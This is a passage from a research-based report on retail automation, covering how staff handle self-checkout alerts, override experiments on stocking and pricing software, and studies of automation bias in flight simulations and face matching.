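Retailers have also reduced the number of alerts by weakening the checks. Three of the 13 companies in the 2018 study had switched off weight checks, mainly because the alerts frustrated shoppers. Another, which had its tills ignore the first mismatch in each transaction, reported happier customers and no big increase in losses.

Switching the checks off entirely may be more costly. Compared with one grocer's stores that had no self-checkouts, losses were 52% higher in its stores whose self-checkouts weighed the shopping and 147% higher in those whose self-checkouts did not. But the last group had only 32 stores, and Beck could not establish that the groups were otherwise similar.

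Loss-prevention managers in Beck's survey rated weight checks the most effective control for fixed self-checkouts, while attendants rated them among the least effective of the technologies they were asked about. Both could be right, since managers see the losses and attendants see the false alarms. Ranking alerts by severity might serve both groups better than switching them off, and a later section covers trials of ranking.

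### Approaching a shopper on the machine's word

Staff don't object to alerts in general. In the ECR Retail Loss survey, 90% thought an alert for failed payments would be effective, and many also wanted help spotting missed scans. Their complaints were mostly about having too few colleagues, unreliable machines and not knowing what to say to a shopper who may have done nothing wrong. One asked for training on "how to approach without accusing", and another wanted to know what to do if a shopper becomes defensive.

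Staff have reason to worry, since about a third of those who answered said that violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly in their self-checkout area. Staff who oversaw more tills reported it more often, though busy stores may simply have both more tills and more abuse. The two main triggers they named were shoppers waiting a long time for someone to answer an alert and shoppers being caught with an unscanned item. A false alarm at a busy time can combine the two, because an innocent shopper waits several minutes and is then questioned about theft. The survey by the union Usdaw that Sainsbury's cites covers abuse in general, so it doesn't show how often an alert leads to a confrontation.

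Training appears to make staff more confident. Among staff whose training covered loss prevention, 86% felt prepared to deal with deliberate non-scanning, compared with 66% of those whose training did not. But about a third of trained staff had received only about an hour of training in total, and feeling prepared does not show that they judge alerts correctly.

Some retailers teach attendants to treat a possible theft as a problem with the till. In the 2018 study, one interviewee recommended standing beside the shopper, and another gave the example of offering to help with seven yoghurts that "don't seem to have scanned properly". This approach suits weak evidence because the attendant can recover the missing items without deciding whether the shopper meant to steal them. If the alert was false, she has only offered unnecessary help, which is easier to apologise for than an accusation. But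 this takes longer than pressing a button on a handset, and an attendant with eight busy tills will often not have time.

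## Stock and price recommendations: what happens when staff override them

Retailers can evaluate overrides of order and price recommendations by comparing profit with and without them, whereas an attendant who clears a self-checkout alert seldom finds out whether she was right. Some retailers have made this comparison in experiments, and people did better than the software in some cases and worse in others. Most of the people studied had more authority than a shop-floor associate. They were store managers, country managers, category managers and merchants (the head-office staff who decide what the stores sell).

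### Products that merchants refused to drop

A car-parts retailer with about 2,800 stores had a tool that flagged products for removal from particular stores. Its merchants could override it and keep a product on sale. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports what happened when the retailer randomly took that power away.

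The experiment covered 4,397 products. For each one, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation and removed the product in 15% of the stores, chosen at random. The merchant's decision stood in the other 85%. Because the split was random, a consistent difference in profit between the two groups should come from the merchants' decisions.

On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased profit for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. Per store, ignoring the merchant lost roughly two and a half to four times as much profit on a growing product as it gained on an older one.

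This is probably because a new product has little sales history for a tool to work from. A merchant might know that a popular car model is reaching the age when a certain part wears out, which past sales of the part wouldn't show. If a part has sold steadily for ten years, its sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

The evidence for a difference by product age is stronger than the evidence for the average effect. When the researchers repeated the analysis under different assumptions, the average effect was usually significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the customary 5%, while the effect for growing products was significant at 1%. The tool proposed only removals, so every override kept a product in a store, and the experiment can't show how well merchants do when they cut an order or add a product.

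### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite average result. The chain's merchants could adjust the demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with using the unadjusted forecast.

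The two experiments involved different products and decisions, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether people should correct the inputs and leave the decision to the software. That approach may be right, since a merchant who knows about demand doesn't necessarily know how to balance it against storage costs.

Most of the gain came from a small share of the products. The experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by total margin in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about 66% of the net gain, and the top fifth for 97%. Adjustments reduced profit in three of the lower tenths, though the evidence for one of those was weak. Growing products again benefited most, but there were only 521 of them.

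Merchants' changes made forecasts significantly more accurate for high-margin products, but no better and possibly worse for low-margin ones. The merchants may have taken more care with products that mattered more.

Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the change a person makes to it. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance (a measure of how widely the errors spread) is:

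var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term is the noise that people add by making changes at all. The third is negative if they tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower ones that are too high. Their changes therefore reduce the spread of errors only if:

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

A person with useful knowledge can still fail this test by making changes that are too big. Suppose an invented bakery's software forecasts are typically out by 10 loaves. If a manager typically changes them by 4 loaves, her changes help if their correlation with the software's errors is more negative than −0.2. If she typically changes them by 16 loaves, the correlation has to be more negative than −0.8, which would take remarkable insight.

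In the spare-parts experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, so they passed comfortably. (The condition leaves out bias, a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, but these merchants barely changed that.)

Adjustments by other forecasters have had more mixed results. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, particularly large ones, typically helped. Optimism about sales could explain this pattern.

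Kesavan and colleagues measured both forecast accuracy and profit, and found that accuracy is only a rough guide to profit. A forecast that is off by ten units for a cheap washer may cost less than one that is off by one unit for an alternator.

### Store managers who ordered early

Sometimes the forecast is fine but the system leaves out a cost. Van Donselaar and colleagues studied store managers at five supermarkets in one chain, using data on 19,417 combinations of product and store (*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, 2010). The managers consistently moved orders from the busiest days to quieter ones.

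For example, suppose the system recommends 120 cases for Friday and 60 for Tuesday, and staff can shelve 90 cases a day in normal hours. On Friday, they would have to work overtime to shelve the other 30 cases or leave them in the back room while shelves sit empty. If the manager moves those 30 cases forward to Tuesday, the store holds them for three extra days, which costs £9 at an invented rate of 10p per case per day. If the overtime would have cost £40, the override saves £31, even though the software predicted demand perfectly.

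Van Donselaar and colleagues could explain much of the pattern in the managers' changes by features such as case size relative to average sales and the shelf space available. They concluded that the managers were improving on the system by considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from keeping shelves full, both of which the system ignored.

The study didn't randomly block overrides, so its evidence that they helped is less direct than that from the merchants' experiments. But it showed that a retailer could learn from overrides. Its method adjusted the system's orders by imitating the managers, and spread the work more evenly than they had, with similar average stock. Once a system includes handling costs, a manager no longer needs to correct for them every week and can keep her overrides for one-off events, such as a road closure outside the shop.

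### Why people ignore good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is a preference for human decisions over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better. HKUST (2023), a summary of research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, notes that people may follow a human's decision even when they understand that the algorithm's is better.

An override alone isn't evidence of aversion, as the supermarket managers show. People may also ignore advice because following it is hard work or because an old habit is easier. These explanations need different remedies, but field data don't always show which apply.

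*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine company in Tokyo. An algorithm recommended which drinks each machine should stock and updated its recommendations using each week's sales. This raised revenue in simulations. When the workers who made the stocking decisions received the recommendations, they were on average reluctant to follow them, and revenue did not rise.

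The workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, but according to HKUST (2022), they named the extra work as their main reason for not following the advice. Workers have to change the drinks in a machine themselves, and the algorithm apparently did not weigh that effort against the extra revenue. This looks more like a dispute about workload than distrust of algorithms. In the supermarket case, moving an order saved the store money, whereas the vending company might have gained from the extra work its workers preferred to avoid.

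Workers became slightly more willing to follow the algorithm when it took account of their own sales forecasts. Some may have felt more ownership of the result, or the advice may have been closer to what they already planned to do. Workers who adopted the algorithm avoided using it on high-traffic machines, perhaps because a bad choice there would cost more.

At the Spanish fashion retailer Zara, old habits seem to have mattered more. During clearance sales, the manager responsible for prices in each country received weekly recommendations for price cuts from software designed to maximise revenue. A pilot in two countries in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara introduced the software more widely from 2010 but let the managers override it.

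Managers at Zara often overrode the software's price recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of recommendations in the winter 2010 sales, while managers of franchise countries followed 46.4%. Both groups set prices below the software's recommendation more often than above it. The median recommendation was no price cut for the week, while the managers' median choice was a cut of almost 20%.

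Before the software arrived, managers had usually cut a price if the stock looked unlikely to run out by the end of the sale. Cutting prices to clear stock can reduce revenue. In an invented example, a store that can sell 90 dresses at €20 or all 100 at €15 would take in €1,800 at the higher price and €1,500 at the lower one. After the software arrived, managers were more likely to override it when the stock would take longer to sell. Each extra week raised the probability by about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 39% in the countries with Zara's own stores.

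The number of decisions managers faced also affected how often they overrode recommendations. When a product group had one more price level to manage, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to do so, though that result was weaker. When they are busy, some people fall back on a familiar rule, while others follow the software's recommendation.

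Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides to status quo bias, an attachment to the existing way of doing things. The old reports, which the new software still displayed, showed stock and speed of sale prominently but left out the revenue measure that the software maximised. Misaligned pay can't easily explain the overrides, because the managers' incentives were proportional to revenue.

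Zara therefore added that measure to the screen in 2011, with no clear effect on how often managers followed the advice. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, which gave managers something to compare the current figure with. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share followed by managers of Zara's own stores.

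Zara made both changes for everyone at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Adherence to the software's advice rose most, by 15.3 points, among the managers who had followed it least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Part of that could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme next time. Revenue performance also improved between 2010 and 2013, but much else at Zara could have changed in those three years. The main evidence that the advice was worth following is still the 2008 pilot.

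Algorithm aversion isn't universal either. In laboratory research that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca review, people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could make small changes to its output, and less willing in uncertain settings or subjective tasks. In other studies, covered in the next section, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when that advice was wrong.

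### Prices that change without approval

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software sets most prices without anyone having to approve each one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software forecasts weekly demand at 15 possible discounts and then chooses one for each product in each country. Limits on the size of a discount and on the weekly change reduce the risk of an extreme price.

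Category managers can see the result and propose a bigger discount, but not a smaller one. Pricing managers review these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only that the overall discount level suits the country. Human changes accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue in the period studied.

The category managers are fashion specialists who may notice a trend before it appears in the sales figures. But they choose one discount per product for all countries, whereas the software can set a different one in each. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so the managers could hardly set discounts country by country.

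Zalando tested the value of these overrides by secretly blocking some of them. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of the overrides that its software predicted would do worst. The second lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products, whether or not anyone had overridden the price. The table shows the effect of blocking overrides, and its second column includes only products that had an override.

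| Effect of blocking | Overrides predicted to do worst | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The 237% increase could be a modest gain in euros, because profit under the managers' discounts seems to have been small, and for one half of these products it was negative. Still, blocking this group of overrides clearly increased profit.

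In the second experiment, Huelden and colleagues split the overrides in half by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, though that increase was not statistically significant. Zalando could therefore do better by screening overrides than by accepting or refusing them all.

Software that screens managers' overrides may undervalue a discount based on a trend that is missing from its data. The second experiment suggests that the predictions were useful on average, but the software could still have blocked some good overrides. A retailer could let managers appeal blocked overrides, or exempt products with little sales history, where the car-parts merchants did best.

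Two weeks is also a short time for judging a discount in fashion. Discounting a coat in October may lose money at first but avoid a larger discount in January, if the coat would otherwise have stayed in the warehouse. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which gave them unusual access to its data and an interest in the result.

Automated pricing can go badly wrong without supervision or limits. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that software priced at $23 million, and thousands of products that software priced at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A person would have noticed either price at once, but a simple rule against large price changes would also have blocked them. Human approval is more useful when the error looks plausible, such as 40% off a coat that would have sold just as well at 20% off.

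Neither Zalando's experiments nor the two with merchants involved fresh food, where a wrong order can't wait on the shelf for a buyer.

### Empty shelves and wrong stock records

When software places the orders, an associate may have little say over the quantities, but she can still influence them through the stock record, the system's count of how many units the store has.

Stock records are often wrong. At 11 stores of one major grocery chain, the record was wrong for about 65% of the products examined. The typical error was three or four units, or roughly a third of the stock. Theft, breakages and missed scans leave the record too high.

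A stock record that is too high can keep a shelf empty for a long time. Suppose the system reorders a sauce when stock falls to three jars. The record shows five, but someone has stolen them all. No one can buy a jar that isn't there, so the record stays at five and the system never reorders. The store loses every sale after the theft, and its sales data look as if customers have stopped wanting the sauce. If the record is too low, the system sends jars the store doesn't need.

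A shelf camera can catch the gap directly. Without one, software can look for products that have stopped selling and alert an associate to check them. How much a run without sales means depends on how fast the product normally sells. If sales arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of selling none from a full shelf is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the number the store would expect to sell in that time. If a share s of products is out of stock at any moment, then:

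P(empty, given no sales) = s / (s + (1 − s) × e⁻ᵐ)

*An examination of the causes for retail stockouts* cites a global average stockout rate of 8.3%, which can serve as s, the chance that a shelf is empty before considering today's sales. If a product normally sells three a day and none sell today, the chance that the shelf is empty rises to about 65%. If it normally sells one every two days, the chance is only 13%. Under the first section's invented weighting, a shelf check is worthwhile once the chance reaches 25%, so only the first alert justifies one. The system would need six days without a sale to have equally strong evidence about the slower product, assuming the shelf was empty the whole time.

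An associate who goes to look can find out why a product isn't selling. It may be in the back room, on the wrong shelf or behind another product, or the store may have none left. Sales data show zero sales in all these cases. *An examination of the causes for retail stockouts* recommends manual audits because they give managers enough detail about causes to decide what to fix first.

If she finds no jars and closes the alert because there is nothing to put out, the record still shows five and the system still won't reorder. She has to correct the count to zero. Retailers that measure only how quickly staff close shelf alerts would reward her for skipping that correction. Her correction can also be wrong. If she counts zero while a case is sitting in the back room, the system orders stock the store already has.

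The effect of such alerts on sales is harder to measure. Suppliers' claims about fewer empty shelves don't show how often staff respond or what they find. A fair test would send alerts for a random selection of suspect products, send none for the rest, and compare sales between the two groups.

### When an override is likely to help

An associate can apply the covariance condition before changing an order by asking whether she has information that the forecast lacks. News of a cancelled school fair qualifies if the software doesn't track local events. A feeling that bread has been selling well lately probably doesn't, because the software already has the sales figures. Even with good information, she still needs to change the order by about the right amount.

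To learn how far to depart from the software's recommendations, an employee needs to see how her overrides turned out, but some are much harder to judge than others. If the software recommends 40 loaves and she orders 50 and sells 47, the record shows that her override gained seven sales and wasted three loaves. If it recommends 50 and she orders 40 and sells them all, the total doesn't show whether she avoided waste or turned customers away. The time of the last sale would help, because selling out at noon suggests more missed sales than selling out at closing.

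Incentives can spoil an override even if her forecast is perfect. If each loaf earns €1.50 when sold and costs the store €0.50 when wasted, the most profitable order is large enough to meet demand on this share of days:

1.50 / (1.50 + 0.50) = 75%

But suppose the manager's bonus treats each wasted loaf as a €1.50 loss. Her best order then meets demand on only 1.50 / 3.00, or 50%, of days. She will keep reducing the software's orders and the store will keep running out of bread, even though she forecasts demand correctly. Waste is easier to count than missed sales, so a target based on what the store can measure will tend to encourage orders that are too small.

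Tying pay to revenue doesn't ensure that staff make decisions that raise it. Zara's managers earned more when revenue rose and still followed a rule that reduced it. The vending-machine workers also had a reason to want higher sales, but they had to do the extra work. A shop associate could face the same conflict if an order is due to arrive when she is alone on the late shift. If she cuts the order, the retailer should find out whether she was avoiding work that would have earned more than it cost or, like the supermarket managers, had noticed a cost that the system left out.

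Asking associates for a short reason with each override would help, as long as doing so doesn't discourage them from disagreeing. The retailer could then let the software's original recommendation stand in a small random share of these cases, as the car-parts chain did, and compare the results for each reason. It might find that associates are right about local events and wrong about the weather, and give them more authority to override for local events than for the weather.

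## Experiments on automation bias

The retailers in the previous section measured what happened when staff overrode software. Cases where staff go along with software that is wrong are harder to measure, because a retailer would need to know which alerts were wrong and what the associate would have done without them. Psychologists avoid this problem by setting tasks with known answers and having a computer give some wrong ones. They started with aviation tasks, and the experiments most similar to a face-match alert simulate passport checks.

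### The simulated flights

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed.

To find out whether an aid causes errors, researchers have to compare people doing the same task with and without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that made this comparison with 80 students. Skitka also describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

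Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The session had 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who looked at them could catch every error.

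| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from the total.)

Students with the aid did nothing about 41% of the events the aid missed, while students without it overlooked only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

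Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap between the two groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Students with the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct answers than students without it on the events the aid got right, and about six fewer on the rest. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how serious each type of error is, and the experiment counted them all equally.

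Skitka repeated the task with 144 students, all of whom had the aid. They overlooked an average of 1.85 of the six events it missed and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. (A later section covers the remedies she tested, which included a second crew member and training.)

### Not looking, not believing, or leaving it to the machine

A student who follows a wrong instruction from the computer may not have looked at the gauge. She may also have seen a normal reading but trusted the computer's instruction instead, or felt that the decision was the computer's to make. The reason matters for shops because making an associate look at the evidence helps only if she would believe what she saw.

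To separate these explanations, Skitka gave people the conflicting evidence directly. In one study, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. The description included the gauge readings, so nobody could overlook them. If people discount other evidence or defer to computers, the students should still have favoured the computer.

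On average, the students followed the gauges and the computer about equally, scoring 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had followed wrong instructions mainly because they failed to check them.

In a questionnaire after the flight task, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility tended to be those who had followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They may have stopped checking because they thought monitoring was the aid's job, in which case deference and lack of checking are parts of the same explanation. Exaggerated trust explains the results less well, since students on average thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, and they were actually right 94% of the time.

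People in the flight task may also have followed the aid's wrong instructions because they preferred acting to doing nothing, regardless of whether the advice came from a computer. Those instructions always called for action, while the gauges usually showed that none was needed. Skitka therefore asked 61 students to imagine running a nuclear power plant. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed a problem and the computer did not.

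Students chose to shut down the reactor about seven times in ten, whether it was the computer or the gauges that indicated a shutdown. Each choice counted as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average score was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown, so students followed the computer in 68% of those choices. It was −0.38 when the gauges did, so they followed the gauges in 69%.

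Store alerts nearly always call for action, so staff who seem to be obeying the software may sometimes be reluctant to do nothing after a warning. A colleague's handwritten note about a suspected thief might have much the same effect.

These scenarios are weaker evidence about what people do when they have to interpret what they see. The students knew exactly what the gauges showed and how reliable they were. An associate looking at two blurred photographs knows neither. Experiments with faces suggest that an alert can influence her even after she has looked at the photographs.

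### Why people watch a reliable aid less closely

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to monitor automation too little. They explained both largely in terms of attention and concluded that experts as well as novices are susceptible. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a related experiment with professional pilots working in pairs.

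People gain little from checking a reliable aid. In the student experiment, the aid missed only six events in more than an hour, so most looks at the gauges revealed nothing it hadn't already reported, but every lapse of attention in the joystick task had an immediate penalty. If an aid missed only one event in a thousand, people would have even less reason to look, and they might be less likely to notice the one it missed.

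It can be perfectly rational to follow such an aid without checking. Let p be the probability that an alert is right, d the chance that a check would catch a wrong one, and L the cost of acting on a wrong alert. Ignoring the risk that the check rejects a correct alert, its expected benefit is:

benefit of checking = (1 − p) × d × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of alerts are right and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. If a wrong freezer alert wastes £5 of someone's time, checking each alert is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £5, or 20p, which pays for about a minute of an associate's time. If a wrong face match leads to an accusation that does £500 of harm, checking is worth £20, which justifies a much longer check. Trusting the handset without checking can therefore be sensible for freezer alerts but reckless for face matches. An associate who gets both kinds of alert on one device may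 not adjust her habits for each.

The flight experiment partly supports this defence. A student who only followed the aid would have got 88 events right, compared with an average of 83.7 for students working alone. But if students checked less to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and Skitka found no significant difference. They didn't find the task any easier either. This is only a null result from 80 people, but it suggests that they made little use of the attention they saved. They could also have got every event right by combining the aid with the accurate instruments in front of them.

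### Comparing strangers' faces

*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026), a study of Italy's image recognition system, distinguishes face recognition, which means identifying someone from memory, from face matching, which means comparing pictures directly. A guard who knows a repeat offender by sight is recognizing a face, while an associate who receives two photographs of a stranger has to match them, which is much harder. People match familiar faces easily, but their average accuracy with unfamiliar ones is often only 70–80%, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024).

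Face recognition software can make the comparison even harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport pictures and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the trials, the researchers replaced one of these with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that none of the eight faces matched.

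Thirty-six students were right on only 45.1% of the trials with adult faces, 41.1% of those with adolescents and 39.0% of those with children. In a second experiment, which gave participants up to 18 seconds per trial, the researchers included passport staff:

| Group | People tested | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
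| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, because the applicant was absent from half of the lists. Random choices among the nine possible answers would have scored far lower than the first two groups did, so their scores don't mean they were guessing. But the passport staff did no better than people with no experience, even though they checked about 60 lists a day at work. Accuracy was also unrelated to years of service, and individual passport officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

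The specialists overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else. They did better overall because they chose the wrong person less often. That would be a valuable skill in a shop, where the same mistake means approaching an innocent shopper. But only seven specialists took part, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training, practice or natural ability explained their results.

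The experiment measures how well people check the software's suggestions, not automation bias itself, because no group did the same task without the software. The task was harder than a shop's check in some ways, because the adult photographs were almost ten years apart on average and a database of a million faces contains closer lookalikes than a shop's watchlist. But passport photographs are much better than most pictures from a shop entrance.

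*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports results for a simpler task, in which people judge one pair of faces at a time. Without a verdict from the computer, participants correctly judged 74–88% of pairs that showed the same person and 40–69% of pairs that showed different people.

These figures can replace the invented ones for the associate's check in the first section. In that example, the system produced 3.6 true alerts and 4.0 false ones a day. At the top of both ranges, an associate would accept 88% of the true matches and 31% of the false ones, leaving 3.2 true and 1.2 false alerts a day. Precision would rise from 47% to 72%. At the bottom of both ranges, it would rise only to 53%. Both are well below the 95% that the first section's weighting required before an accusation.

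With the stricter threshold, the same check would raise precision from 89% to between 91% and 96%. A good checker could therefore only just reach the required level if the software had already removed most of the false matches. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that seeing the alert doesn't affect the checker's judgement.

### When the computer has already answered

Several experiments have tested automation bias in face matching by showing people a computer's verdict along with the faces. Fysh and Bindemann found that participants were more accurate when the computer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people generally did worse with a wrong verdict than with none.

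Howard and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate how similar two faces looked. Mueller and colleagues report that participants gave higher ratings when the computer had labelled the faces as the same person. The researchers had assigned the labels at random, so the labels themselves must have shifted the ratings. Barragan and colleagues later found a larger effect when the lower half of the faces was covered. A shopper's mask or scarf may therefore leave an associate with less of the face to compare and make her rely more on the alert.

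Participants in these experiments had both faces on the screen. Some may have looked less carefully because they already had an answer, but it is hard to rate how similar two faces are without looking at them. So a procedure that only requires the associate to open the two photographs can't be relied on to remove the alert's influence.

People also sometimes overrule the computer when it is right. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which most participants matched faces better with help from highly accurate software. But the average participant with this help still did far worse than the software alone. Participants missed some of its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions, even though they knew how accurate it was.

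Mueller and colleagues then tested software that made no errors on the faces used. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed two different people, and told them the software had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair without help, saw the software's answer and then judged the pair again. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

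The software's help improved both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. Nobody got every pair right, although anyone could have done so by copying the software's answers. How much people said they trusted AI didn't predict how closely they followed it, so choosing staff who say they are sceptical of AI may not protect shoppers.

The similarity score did change how people used the advice. Participants who saw it changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold, where software is more likely to be wrong. Those who saw only a verdict adjusted their confidence by about the same amount for every pair. This supports showing staff the score, which Rite Aid generally left out of its alerts.

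The group that saw only verdicts was also more likely to answer "same person", even in their first judgement of each pair, before they saw the computer's answer for it. This tendency appeared in the first quarter of the experiment. Mueller and colleagues attribute it to seeing "match" repeatedly.

But a third group of 111 people judged the same faces without computer help, and they leaned towards "same person" about as strongly as those who saw only verdicts. So the scores may have reduced a bias people already had, rather than the verdicts creating one. The paper still supports showing scores, but its evidence that bare verdicts bias people is weaker than its title suggests.

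### When wrong matches are rare

Most face-matching tests use equal numbers of matching and mismatching pairs, but very few people in real identity checks use someone else's passport. People are worse at noticing things they seldom see. According to Mueller and colleagues, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that participants missed about 25% of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

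For a shop, the mismatches are wrong alerts. If the result carries over, improving the software's precision will make staff worse at catching the errors that remain. Applying Papesh and Goldinger's rates to 100 alerts gives:

| Precision of the alerts | Wrong alerts | Share that staff accept | Wrong alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Better software still protects more shoppers, because staff accept five wrong alerts instead of 12.5. The number of wrong alerts falls by a factor of five, but the number that staff accept falls only by a factor of 2.5. A retailer that assumed its staff would still catch three-quarters of the errors would expect them to accept only 2.5, half the true number.

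At Foodstuffs North Island, staff did not confirm 31% of alerts, a figure between the two cases in the table. Facewatch claims far higher accuracy for Sainsbury's alerts. If managers see that accuracy in practice, they will almost never see a wrong match.

In a shop where alerts have very low precision, few alerts are true matches, and staff may get used to answering "no". White and colleagues raise a similar concern about passport offices, where one estimate put fraudulent applications at about one in 400. The applicant appeared in half of the lists their participants saw, so passport staff may do even worse at finding real fraud than the results suggest.

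### From the laboratory to the shop floor

No published controlled experiment appears to have measured how often shop staff act on a store's alerts when some of them are wrong. The nearest evidence is a study of supermarket cashiers by Kemp and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues report that the cashiers matched faces no better than untrained people did. This doesn't show how an alert affects shop workers.

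The findings probably apply best to shop work that resembles the experimental tasks. An associate who relies on freezer alerts and stops reading the thermometers is much like a student who stopped watching the gauges. Both have a second source of information that is easy to read, and both have other work to attend to. A self-checkout attendant can also check an alert against something definite, the shopper's bag. For face matches, the passport experiments are a better guide, because the associate's own check is also unreliable.

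Time pressure could make matters worse, but these experiments don't directly test it. Mueller and colleagues' participants took an average of 22 minutes to make 324 judgements, or about four seconds each, and nobody was hurrying them. A shop associate might do better than they did if able to examine two pictures for a full minute, or worse if glancing at a handset while serving a customer. White and colleagues cite earlier research which found that facial examiners' advantage is clearest when they have longer to look, so people may make less use of whatever skill they have in a hurried check.

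Training in the experiments was short, as it often is in shops. The flight students got instructions and two five-minute practice runs, and were told beforehand that the aid could make errors. Many shop associates wouldn't get even that warning. The passport staff show that years of practice don't make up for limited training in comparing faces, perhaps because people seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong.

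Alerts are also much less frequent in shops. The flight students dealt with an event about every 40 seconds, whereas the average Foodstuffs store received about two face-match alerts a week. The experiments that showed the effect of rare mismatches had people judge many pairs in one sitting. An associate with days between alerts may not develop the same expectation, or may develop it from what colleagues tell her.

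The presence of customers could make staff either more or less prone to automation bias. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' experiments faced no penalty for a wrong answer, while an associate who accuses an innocent shopper faces an embarrassing and possibly angry scene. That gives her a reason to look harder than a participant would. But the cases at Rotorua and East Dulwich suggest that staff who have made up their minds don't always use the evidence a shopper offers.

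Physical risk may matter most in alerts about violent people, which retailers use to justify these systems. Skitka's scenarios offer slight evidence of its effect. She asked 69 students to imagine that either their car's computer or its gauges warned of engine trouble while the other showed nothing wrong. They tended to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, whichever source gave the warning, but showed no such preference in a dangerous one, where stopping put them at risk. In the nuclear scenario, the preference for a shutdown was stronger when doing nothing could have released radioactivity.

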